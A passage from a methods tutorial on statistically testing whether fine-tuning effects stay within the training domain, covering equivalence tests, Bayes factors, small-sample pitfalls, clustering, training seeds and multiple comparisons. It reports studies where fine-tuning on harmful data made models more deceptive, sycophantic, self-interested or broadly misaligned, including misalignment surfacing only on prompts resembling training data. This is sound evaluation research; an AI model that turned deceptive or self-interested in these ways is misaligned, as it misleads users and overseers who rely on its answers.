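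Suppose the firm's average mark rose from 5.0 to 6.5 on tax and from 7.5 to 8.3 on history. The contrast is still 0.7 marks, but the gains are 30% and 32% of the headroom, so even the small advantage for tax disappears. The firm should calculate these shares from the domain averages, because otherwise a single question that started at 9.9 could dominate the result.

The easiest way to get an interval for the second scale is bootstrapping. The researcher draws a new set of questions at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, recalculates the whole measure, and does this many times. Domingues and colleagues use 300 draws for EMERGE, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the two scales give conflicting results, the researcher can still report that one domain gained more marks, but shouldn't conclude from this that the training had a special effect there.

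## What a null result in the control domain shows

In the tax firm's 12-question study, the average history score rose by 0.8 marks (p = 0.19). The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 2.07, so it includes both zero and the 1.5 marks that the model gained on tax. The result is therefore compatible with a gain confined to tax and with a global shift that raised both scores equally, though many researchers would report that history did not change. It fits the global shift slightly better, because 0.8 is closer to 1.5 than to 0.

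When a control score shows no significant change, the true change may be negligible. But the test may also have been too weak to detect a change that matters, or the score may have been unable to move, for example because it was already at its maximum and couldn't rise. The p-value can't distinguish between these explanations, and only a negligible change supports the claim that the effect stayed in the training domain.

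Researchers often overlook other explanations for a null result. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. In almost all of them, that conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

### Testing whether a change is negligible

A test can rule out changes large enough to matter, though it can't show that a change is exactly zero. Researchers first have to decide how large a change must be to matter, which is called the smallest effect of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) gives an example from back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. Patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same when their rating improves by 9 mm, so a treatment that changes it by less has little practical value.

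The tax firm could set its margin at 0.5 marks, a third of the tax gain. If any global shift would show up in full on the history questions, a shift there of less than 0.5 marks could explain at most a third of the tax gain. The firm should choose the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards it could always find one that its data satisfy. It should also set the margin in marks rather than standard deviations, which depend on the choice of questions.

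An equivalence test checks whether the change is smaller than the margin. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range from $-\delta$ to $+\delta$:

$$t_L = \frac{\bar d_C + \delta}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar d_C - \delta}{SE} .$$

For the firm's history questions, with a mean change of 0.8, a standard error of 0.58 and a margin of 0.5, the steps are:

1. Test against a fall of 0.5 marks. The t statistic is (0.8 + 0.5)/0.58 = 2.25, which gives p = 0.02. The firm can rule out a fall of half a mark or more.
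2. Test against a rise of 0.5 marks. The t statistic is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.58 = 0.52. To rule out a rise of half a mark or more, it would have to be below −1.80, so this test fails (p = 0.69).
3. Conclude that the change is negligible only if both tests are significant. Here, the firm can't.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests, more quickly. Each test has a 5% error rate, so both are significant exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The firm's interval runs from −0.24 to 1.84, and its upper end is far above the margin of 0.5.

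With 12 questions, the firm would probably have failed whatever the model did. The interval extends 1.04 marks on either side of the mean, so even an average change of exactly zero would not have passed. If the true change is zero, the number of questions that gives an 80% chance of passing is approximately

$$n = (z_{0.05} + z_{0.10})^2\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2 = (1.645 + 1.282)^2\left(\frac{2.0}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 137 .$$

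Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired changes, and the two $z$ values come from the 5% error rate and from half of the 20% chance of failing. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. Assuming a true change of zero is also optimistic. If the true change in history were 0.25 marks, still well inside the margin, the firm would need about 400 questions.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test for. With 12 questions, that would be at least 1.7 marks, more than the entire tax gain. A margin that wide is useless for showing selectivity, but stating it would make the study's weakness obvious.

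Running an equivalence test alongside the ordinary test against zero gives four possible outcomes. The invented results below all use a standard deviation of 2.0 and an equivalence margin of 0.5.

| Control questions | Mean change | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 | −0.47 to 2.07 | −0.24 to 1.84 | Undetermined |
| 150 | 0.1 | −0.22 to 0.42 | −0.17 to 0.37 | Negligible, and possibly zero |
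| 150 | 0.8 | 0.48 to 1.12 | 0.53 to 1.07 | A change that matters |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.30 | A real but negligible change |

A large benchmark is likely to produce a result like the one in the last row. A researcher who looked only at the p-values would report spillover in the last study and none in the first, although the first study's result is compatible with a far larger change.

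Lakens gives an example of a successful equivalence test. In an earlier experiment, people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgements. A replication with 184 participants found average ratings of 5.22 with organic food and 5.25 without it, on a seven-point scale. The equivalence margin was 0.384 points, the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Both one-sided tests were significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004), so the replication ruled out any effect that the original study could have detected reliably.

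Harms and Lakens recommend stating the margin in the conclusion. The firm should write that it could rule out history changes larger than 0.5 marks, not that there was no effect. This would still not show selectivity, because the 95% interval for the tax gain runs from 0.23 to 2.77 marks, so that gain could also be smaller than 0.5. To claim that tax changed more than history, the firm has to test the interaction contrast.

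Small changes can also add up. In medicine, a series of trials with wide margins could in theory let each new treatment be slightly worse than the last, although Harms and Lakens cite research suggesting that this is not a major problem in practice. A firm that retrains its model every month could lose 0.4 marks on history each time and still pass every test against the previous version, so it should also compare each new version with the original base model.

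### Bayes factors and their dependence on the prior

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For a control domain, it is

$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{no change})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{alternative})} .$$

A Bayes factor of 4 in favour of no change means that the data are four times as probable if nothing changed as they are under the alternative. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence for no change. But to calculate it, the researcher has to specify how probable each size of change would be if there were one. The result can depend heavily on this prior distribution.

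The table gives Bayes factors for the firm's history result of 0.8 marks under four alternatives. For simplicity, the calculation treats the standard error as known.

| Alternative to "no change" | Bayes factor in favour of no change |
|---|---|
| History changed by 1.5 marks, the same as tax | 0.8 |
| Changes typically around 0.5 marks, in either direction | 0.9 |
| Changes typically around 1.5 marks, in either direction | 1.2 |
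| Changes typically around 5 marks, in either direction | 3.4 |

The last three rows use a bell-curve prior centred on zero, with the typical size as its standard deviation. The first three results are so close to 1 that the data hardly favour either hypothesis. The last appears to give moderate support for no change only because the alternative is implausible. That alternative predicts changes of 5 marks on a 10-mark scale, so almost any modest result counts against it. A researcher could make nearly any weak null look convincing by choosing a vague enough alternative.

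Harms and Lakens apply an equivalence test and a Bayes factor to the same invented trial, in which 664 patients with back pain either took a meditation class or stayed on a waiting list. The groups' pain scores differed by 1.9 mm (p = 0.10), and the equivalence test easily ruled out a difference as large as the 9 mm margin. The Bayes factor was only 2.95 in favour of no difference, which by a common convention is barely worth mentioning. The prior was centred on the effect of earlier psychological treatments, which had reduced pain by about 0.62 standard deviations, or roughly 9 mm. But it was a bell curve that also covered much smaller benefits, and a benefit of 2 mm is hard to tell from none. The trial therefore ruled out a benefit of 9 mm but gave little reason to prefer zero to a small benefit.

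To find the probability that nothing changed, a researcher also has to multiply the Bayes factor by the odds before the study. Someone who thought no change was four times as likely as the alternative would end up with odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of no change after a Bayes factor of 2.95. For most fine-tuning studies, an equivalence test is probably better, because a single margin is easier to justify than a whole distribution. Researchers who prefer Bayes factors should report them for several reasonable priors.

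### When no control answer changes

Because gains and losses can cancel out in the mean, it is useful to count the changed answers too. Suppose the firm has 20 control questions with right-or-wrong answers, and not one answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This looks like a perfect null, but 20 questions could easily miss an uncommon change. If a proportion $p$ of all such questions would change, the probability of seeing none among 20 is $(1-p)^{20}$. The largest proportion that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

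$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14 .$$

If none of 20 control questions shows a change, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 14%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a quick approximation, here 15%. Bringing the bound below 1% would take about 300 questions without a single change.

The calculation assumes that the questions are drawn independently from the subject the firm cares about. If all 20 are about the Tudors, the result is weak evidence about the rest of history. Bootstrapping also fails here, because every resample contains only unchanged answers, so the interval would run from 0% to 0% however few questions the firm had used.

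### Positive controls

A narrow interval can't show that the experiment worked. Lakens points out that this makes the absence of an effect harder to demonstrate than its presence, since a badly run experiment can easily produce a null result. For example, if the firm accidentally tested the base model twice, its control score would pass any equivalence test that used enough questions.

To interpret a null result, researchers use a positive control, a measurement that must change if the training worked and the test is sensitive enough. The most obvious choice is the score on new questions in the training domain. If a model trained on tax questions shows no change on new tax questions, an unchanged score in the control domain, such as history, is not evidence for or against selectivity.

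The control questions also need a sensitivity check. If the firm expects fine-tuning to make answers shorter, it can ask the base model to answer the history questions in one sentence and see whether the score changes. If the answers get shorter but the score stays the same, an unchanged score after fine-tuning can't rule out a shift towards terse answers, and the firm would have to measure answer length directly or mark the answers differently. The check takes little compute because it needs no training.

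Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, report a null result with a convincing positive control. They trained GPT-4.1-mini to state how confident it was in each answer, using general knowledge, mathematics and trivia questions, and tested whether its stated confidence matched how often it was right. On new questions of the same kinds, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 0.57 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.59). For school mathematics, the gap fell from 0.75 to 0.04.

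Accuracy, by contrast, changed by 0.01 (95% interval −0.00 to 0.03, p = 0.14). Accuracy is a control measure on the same questions rather than a control domain, but a null result can be interpreted in the same way. The large improvement in confidence shows that the training took effect. The three test sets had 1,000, 1,000 and 559 questions, enough to rule out a loss of one percentage point or a gain of much more than three. Accuracy also could have risen or fallen, because the base model's most frequent answer was right on 31%, 23% and 56% of the questions in the three sets.

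Steyvers and colleagues had good reason to expect this null, because their training data contained no new facts. For each training question, they sampled ten answers from the model and trained it on the most frequent one, whether or not it was correct. They tested the change only against zero, but readers can apply their own equivalence margin to the published interval. The result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points and fail one with a margin of one point. A small gain is quite possible, since a model's most frequent answer is often better than a single random one.

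### A precise null that can't show confinement

The emergent-misalignment benchmark EMERGE includes an even more precise null result that is much harder to interpret. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on the same 13 harmful datasets as their other models. Its average shift outside the training domain was 0.001 of the available headroom, with a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.002, which would pass an equivalence test with almost any margin. The base model hallucinated on 23.5% of the relevant prompts and deceived on 62.3%, so both rates had room to rise or fall.

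Two of the datasets directly train a behaviour the benchmark measures, hallucination or sycophancy. Domingues and colleagues used them to check whether the fine-tuning had taken effect. The table gives the shift in the trained behaviour, again as a share of headroom, next to each model's average shift outside the training domain.

| Model | Hallucination, after training on it | Sycophancy, after training on it | Average shift outside the training domain |
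|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.995 | 0.675 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.974 | 0.224 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.831 | 0.455 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.479 | 0.832 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.672 | 0.263 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.930 | 0.535 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

This check found no sign that Qwen3.8-27B had picked up even the behaviours it was trained on. Its coherence barely changed, while six of the other models lost between 11 and 27 percentage points. The simplest explanation is that the training hardly affected this model.

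Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's architecture may explain the null result. They trained with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to some of its parts. Only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers use full attention to pass information between words. The other 48 use a state-space pathway, and the researchers added no matrices to it. They report that the training converged and that the added matrices were active during testing. This makes a loading error unlikely, but the matrices may still have been too weak to change the model's answers. Training the state-space pathway as well, or all the weights, would test this explanation.

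The check is coarse because the benchmark's exclusion rule left only 23 of 400 questions for hallucination and 71 of 400 for sycophancy. Still, six other models shifted by between 0.22 and 0.995 on the same questions, so the check can detect learning that spreads to new subjects.

A more serious limitation is that the remaining questions are all on subjects absent from the training data. Qwen3.8-27B may have learned to hallucinate only about the subjects it was trained on, which would be a confined change, or it may have learned nothing. Both would produce the zeros in the table, so this null result can't show confinement. New questions on the trained subjects would distinguish these two cases, but the benchmark doesn't include any.

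The results for Gemma-4-31B show that training can have an effect even when the check fails. The model hardly changed on either trained behaviour but became more deceptive, so its small shifts on most other behaviours are better evidence of resistance than Qwen3.8-27B's are.

### Nulls that depend on the prompt

Even a precise null with a working positive control applies only to the kinds of prompt tested. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a change can appear on prompts that resemble the training context even when it is absent on ordinary prompts. The tax firm should therefore ask its history questions both as an ordinary user would and with the system prompt and layout of the tax training examples. If the history score changes only in the second case, the effect has spread beyond tax, but only users whose prompts resemble the training data are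 likely to encounter it.

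## What goes wrong with small paired samples

The tax firm marked its answers out of 10, so almost every question could show some change. If it had marked them only right or wrong, most of its 12 tax questions would probably have had the same result before and after fine-tuning, and unchanged results add no information to a paired test. If five answers changed, all from wrong to right, the score would rise by 42 percentage points, yet the standard exact test would give p = 0.0625.

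### Tests that cannot reach significance

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers. It counts the answers that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong, and ignores the rest. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version, which treats each changed answer as a fair coin toss. If fine-tuning made no difference, five changed answers would all go the same way with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625.

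The exact signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and is often used for marks, has the same limit. With $n$ non-zero changes, there are $2^n$ equally likely patterns of rises and falls. Two are the most extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$.

| Informative pairs | Smallest p, exact tests | Smallest p, mid-p McNemar |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
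| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The interaction contrast has a similar limit. With three questions in each domain, an exact test can shuffle the changes between domains in only 20 ways, so p can't fall below 0.10. With four in each, there are 70 ways, and the minimum is 0.029.

A researcher can recognise this problem when every change goes in the same direction but p is still above 0.05. The best remedy is more questions. Giving marks instead of scoring answers right or wrong, or averaging several answers per question, also helps because fewer questions then show no change. The mid-p version of McNemar's test counts only half the probability of the observed result, so it needs one fewer informative pair to bring p below 0.05. Arawjo (2026) simulated many methods on small test sets in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and recommends the mid-p test for right-or-wrong answers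 and the signed-rank test for marks. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions. The firm's study would fall below that cutoff, which is partly a judgement call.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes averages well when there are many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, then generated 200 test sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

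When a model answers all 12 of 12 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which is obviously too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which here runs from 76% to 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Both came close to 95% coverage even in small sets.

For the change between two models on the same questions, they found that every non-Bayesian method they tried had poor coverage in small sets. They recommend a Bayesian interval that estimates both accuracies and the correlation between the two models' answers. Arawjo compared this with an older formula by Bonett and Price, which had better coverage in the worst cases and never fell below 90%. If $b$ answers improve and $c$ get worse out of $n$, the formula adds one imaginary change in each direction:

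$$\tilde p_b = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde p_c = \frac{c+1}{n+2},$$

$$\tilde p_b - \tilde p_c \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_b + \tilde p_c - (\tilde p_b - \tilde p_c)^2}{n+2}} .$$

With five improvements and no losses among 12 questions, the interval for the gain runs from 4 to 68 points. The normal approximation gives 13 to 71, which makes the gain look more certain than it is.

Differences between the two sets of simulations may explain the disagreement. Bowyer and colleagues mostly drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that their Bayesian method assumes, which favours it. Arawjo included very lopsided cases and small samples from real benchmarks. Neither tested a contrast between two domains. A reasonable approximation to the standard error of that contrast is to calculate the square root from the formula above for each domain, add the squares of the two results, and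 take the square root of the sum.

For marks out of 10, the main precaution is to use the t distribution. With 12 questions, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.20, and an interval that used 1.96 would contain the true change only about 92% of the time. Bootstrapping is not a safe substitute, because Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow with fewer than 100 questions, and *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that t intervals had better coverage than three kinds of bootstrap with samples of 10. Some measures, such as the share of headroom, have no simple t interval. A researcher who bootstraps them with 12 questions should warn readers that the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

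### Repeated answers are not new questions

If the tax firm samples ten answers to each of its 12 questions, it has 120 answers but still only 12 questions. How much information they carry depends on the correlation $\rho$ between answers to the same question. With $n$ questions and $m$ answers to each, the equivalent number of independent answers is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{120}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 22 .$$

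Treating all 120 answers as independent would make the standard error 2.3 times too small. Readers can often spot this mistake because the reported degrees of freedom exceed the number of questions. To avoid it, researchers can average the answers to each question first or calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation among answers to the same question.

Different wordings of one question should be resampled together. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and tested whether they became more self-interested. The test had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and Kaplan calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the 30 questions rather than the 180 wordings.

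The correction can be large in real benchmarks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. It was almost twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages.

Sampling more answers is still worthwhile, because it removes some of the noise. The variance of a mean score has two parts:

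$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{question}} + \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{m}\right).$$

$V_{\text{question}}$ is the variance between questions, and $V_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance between answers to the same question. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the contribution of $V_{\text{answer}}$ to the total variance. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance, and collecting more can reduce it by at most two thirds.

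Averaging many answers per question can help more with paired changes, because subtraction removes much of the variation between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that answer noise usually exceeded question noise when two models answered the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models had to be about 8 points to be significant with one answer per problem, but only 2 to 4 points when many answers were averaged.

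Miller advises against removing answer noise by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero. In the same example, the model would then get each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, so the total variance is no smaller than with one random answer per question. A temperature of zero also changes the behaviour under study, since users will usually get answers at a higher temperature.

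### Questions that share a source

Even differently worded questions may not be independent. If the firm took all 12 history questions from two textbook chapters, a model that had lost its knowledge of one chapter's subject would get several of them wrong.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures how much the number of sources matters. The first test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and scored the same small mathematics model on each set.

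| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about the same width in all four rows, although the true uncertainty more than tripled. Clustering mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in open-source software. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

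Clustered methods don't fully solve the problem when there are very few sources. With two repositories, resampling whole repositories gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one, the intervals never contained it, because a single repository contains no information about differences between repositories. Qiu instead estimated the correlation within sources, $\rho$, from earlier results and multiplied the interval's width by $\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}$, where $V$ is the number of problems per source. For ordinary accuracy, the adjusted intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

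These figures are for one model's score, and the correlation between paired changes may be smaller because shared difficulty cancels. But scores on questions from one template may well change together when fine-tuning alters how a model handles that type of question. Researchers should draw control questions from as many sources as they can and report the number of sources next to the number of questions.

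### One training run

All the intervals so far describe uncertainty about how one particular fine-tuned model would do on other questions of the same kind. They don't cover the variation from repeating the training with another random seed, which changes the order of the examples and some of the starting weights.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and compared data and training recipes. They then repeated one recipe on a Qwen model with three seeds. The data, settings and test questions were identical, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so the differences between runs came from training.

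| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect they measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The logic scores are even more worrying for a study of domain selectivity. If the average weights its three subjects equally, as it appears to, logic fell by about 20 points between the first two runs, while mathematics and commonsense fell by about 1. A researcher comparing two recipes with one run of each could have mistaken this for a domain-specific effect.

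Other measures varied much less. In all three runs the model reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Kaplan also found close agreement between two models trained on the same harmful advice with different seeds, which gave the self-interested answer more often than a comparison model by 12.1 and 12.4 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five runs of each fine-tuning and found that harmfulness always rose, though by varying amounts. Researchers can't know in advance how much their own results will vary between runs.

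With one run, the tax firm can make a claim about the model it trained. That may be all it needs if it plans to deploy that model. To claim that training on tax questions generally has a certain effect, it needs several runs. With $R$ runs, the variance of the average contrast is roughly

$$\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{s_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{s_C^2}{n_C} ,$$

where $V_{\text{run}}$ is the variance of the true contrast between runs. More runs mainly reduce the first term, because every run answers the same questions. Wang criticises studies that measure noise only by repeating runs on a fixed test, since these miss the variation between questions.

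A simple analysis is to calculate the interaction contrast in each run and do a one-sample t-test on the results. The 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the mean with three runs, and 2.78 with five. This interval accounts only for variation between runs on the existing questions. A mixed model with random effects for runs and questions can account for variation in both, but it needs more than a handful of runs to estimate the variation between runs well.

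Detecting modest differences between recipes can require many runs. With the spread that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found, having a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. These numbers are uncertain because the spread is estimated from only three runs. Their estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

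Large effects take fewer training runs to detect. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model five times in each of several conditions and published every result. The main treatment shifted a grammatical preference by 0.66 to 0.84, far more than the control training, which shifted it by −0.02 to 0.06.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested whether training on insecure code caused emergent misalignment in 12 open models, using two seeds. The effect was significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three. A significant result and a non-significant one don't prove that two runs differ, or that two domains do. But a study that ran each of those three models only once could have reported either conclusion.

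### Too few questions to detect the contrast

The firm's interaction contrast was 0.7 marks, with a standard deviation of 2.0 for the changes in each domain. For an 80% chance of detecting a true contrast of that size at the 5% level, the number of questions per domain is

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2 = 2 \times 7.85 \times \left(\frac{2.0}{0.7}\right)^2 \approx 128 .$$

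With 12 questions per domain, the chance is only about 13%.

Testing a contrast takes more questions than testing the gain in the training domain, for two reasons. The contrast includes the noise of both domains, which doubles the number of questions needed in each. It is also usually smaller than the gain in the training domain, because control scores often move in the same direction. If history gains half as much as tax, the contrast is half the tax gain. Halving the effect quadruples the number of questions, and the second domain's noise doubles it again, so each domain needs eight times as many questions as a test of the tax gain alone, and the two domains together need 16 times as many. The firm could detect a tax gain of 1.5 marks with about 14 questions, but it would need about 112 per domain, or 224 in total, to detect a contrast of 0.75.

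Small paired samples usually give a wide interval around the contrast. Kaplan reports the smallest effect a study has an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For the firm that is 2.3 marks, considerably more than its whole tax gain. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect changes of about 3 points when the model gave the same kind of answer 95% of the time. When a model's answers varied more, the change had to be at least 8 to 11 points or so.

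Besides writing more questions, the firm could make each one more informative. If it wrote each history question as a twin of a tax question, and the twins' changes had a correlation of 0.5, it would need 64 pairs instead of 128. If half the variance in the changes came from random differences between answers, averaging ten answers per question would reduce the requirement from 128 to about 70. A small pilot can only roughly estimate the correlation and the share of variance, so it is wise to plan for more questions than these figures.

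### Significant estimates that are too large

Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 12 questions and a standard deviation of 2.0, an average gain has to exceed 2.20 × 0.58, or about 1.27 marks, to be significant. If the true gain is 0.8, every significant estimate is therefore at least 1.6 times too large. This happens even when the researcher makes no mistake, because only estimates that chance has pushed well above the true gain pass the test. Readers are misled when those are the results that get published.

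The inflation is worst when there is no effect. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated correlations between unrelated variables. The false-positive correlations were about 0.5 to 0.75 in size with 15 observations, and about 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. A large effect from a small sample should therefore make readers more cautious, although many find it more convincing.

An inflated estimate can also make the next study too small. If the firm plans for a tax gain of 1.5 marks, it will write 14 new questions, but if the true gain is 0.8, it needs about 49. The firm should plan for the smallest gain that would matter to it.

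The best remedy is to test again with new questions. Kaplan first tested seven kinds of behaviour and chose the two with the clearest shifts for further study. One was self-interest, which had changed by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions, on which self-interest changed by 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17). The original interval included 12, so this was not a failed replication. But anyone who had relied on the first estimate would have expected an effect about 1.5 times as large.

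### Controls selected by the base model's answers

Some studies, including the model-editing benchmark by von Csefalvay and colleagues, keep only control questions that the base model answered correctly. Suppose the base model gets a certain question right 80% of the time when its answers are sampled at random. The question enters the test only if the model got it right, so its score before fine-tuning is always 100%. If fine-tuning changes nothing, the model will still get the question right 80% of the time when retested, so the score will appear to drop by 20 points on average.

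Questions selected because the model answered them correctly once tend to score lower on a retest, through regression to the mean. The drop can be larger when the questions vary in difficulty, because some difficult ones are selected after one lucky answer. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the selected questions have an average chance of two thirds, so their score falls by about 33 points.

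The error can create false selectivity. If the tax score stays the same and the selected history questions lose 20 points, the interaction contrast is 20 points in favour of tax. A firm that wants to fix its model's weaknesses may add to the problem by testing only tax questions that the base model got wrong. A question that the model gets right 30% of the time will then seem to gain 30 points.

A starting score of exactly 100% or 0% is the warning sign. Researchers can check for the problem by running the base model again on the selected questions and seeing whether its score changes. Kaplan applied this check throughout the study by having every model answer every question twice. On the self-interest test, the two sets of answers differed significantly for 2 of 40 models and settings, about as many as expected by chance.

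Measuring the baseline with fresh base-model answers prevents the error. Comparing against a second fine-tuned model also helps, because the base model's lucky score cancels out of the difference between the two fine-tuned models.

### Several control domains and the temptation to choose

More control domains help show how far an effect has spread, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If a firm tests five control domains at the 5% level and none has really changed, independent tests would have a 23% chance ($1 - 0.95^5$) of producing at least one significant result. The risk is somewhat lower for five contrasts that all use the same tax score, because they are correlated.

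Complex designs can hide the number of tests. Makin and Orban de Xivry note that an analysis with three factors, at two, three and three levels, has a 30% chance of finding at least one false effect. A study with two models, three domains and three prompts has this design.

Whether the firm needs a correction for multiple tests depends on its claim. It should use one if it will report spillover when any of the five control domains changes. Holm's method compares the smallest of the five p-values with 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the two smallest are 0.004 and 0.03, only the first counts as significant. For sets of at least 30 questions, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which loses less power because it accounts for the correlation between tests.

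The firm needs no correction for multiple comparisons if it claims that tax changed more than all five controls and requires all five contrasts to be significant, because one chance result can't support that claim. However, the study will need more questions to have a good chance of passing all five tests. The same applies to a claim that all five changes are negligible, if each has to pass its own equivalence test. The firm could also average the five control domains and test a single contrast between tax and that average.

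For studies with several fine-tuned models, Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* how a single mixed-effects model, with random effects for the questions, can extend the paired t-test to any number of models. Comparisons between those models still need a multiple-comparisons correction.

No correction helps if researchers choose the control domain after seeing the results. Suppose fine-tuning raises scores equally on tax and on five control subjects, each with 12 questions. By chance, the smallest gain measured among the control subjects will on average be about 1.16 standard errors, or 0.67 marks, below the true gain. A firm that reported only that subject would typically find a contrast almost as large as the 0.7 in the example, even though the shift was entirely global.

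Choosing individual questions has a similar effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original study of emergent misalignment highlighted eight questions that its researchers had selected for producing interesting behaviour. The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight questions and 6% on 48 preregistered ones, so the selection made a real phenomenon look more than three times as common.

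Preregistration prevents this by recording a dated plan before the researchers see any results. For a study of domain selectivity, the plan should name the control domains and the sources of the questions, the main contrast and its scale, the number of answers and training runs, and any rules for dropping questions. It should also state the correction for multiple tests and the largest change that will count as negligible.

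Making predictions in advance also makes failures visible. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that training on examples with well-structured reasoning would beat a random selection by more than 2 points, but the scores differed by only 0.5. Later, they trained the model to obey requests to think in English. Its compliance rose by 9.1 points, which they reported as a real improvement that fell short of their target. Without that target, they could easily have presented the result as a success.

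Researchers can still explore their data as long as they label those analyses as exploratory. Makin and Orban de Xivry also point out that a preregistered study can follow an exploratory one. The tax firm could treat its 12 questions per domain as a pilot, use them to estimate the standard deviations, and register a larger study with new questions.

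## What studies with control domains have found

When researchers test outside the training domain, they usually find that the change has spread but is smaller there. Fully confined changes and global shifts seem less common, although many studies lack the controls needed to identify them. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice on other subjects.

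### Insecure code and misaligned answers

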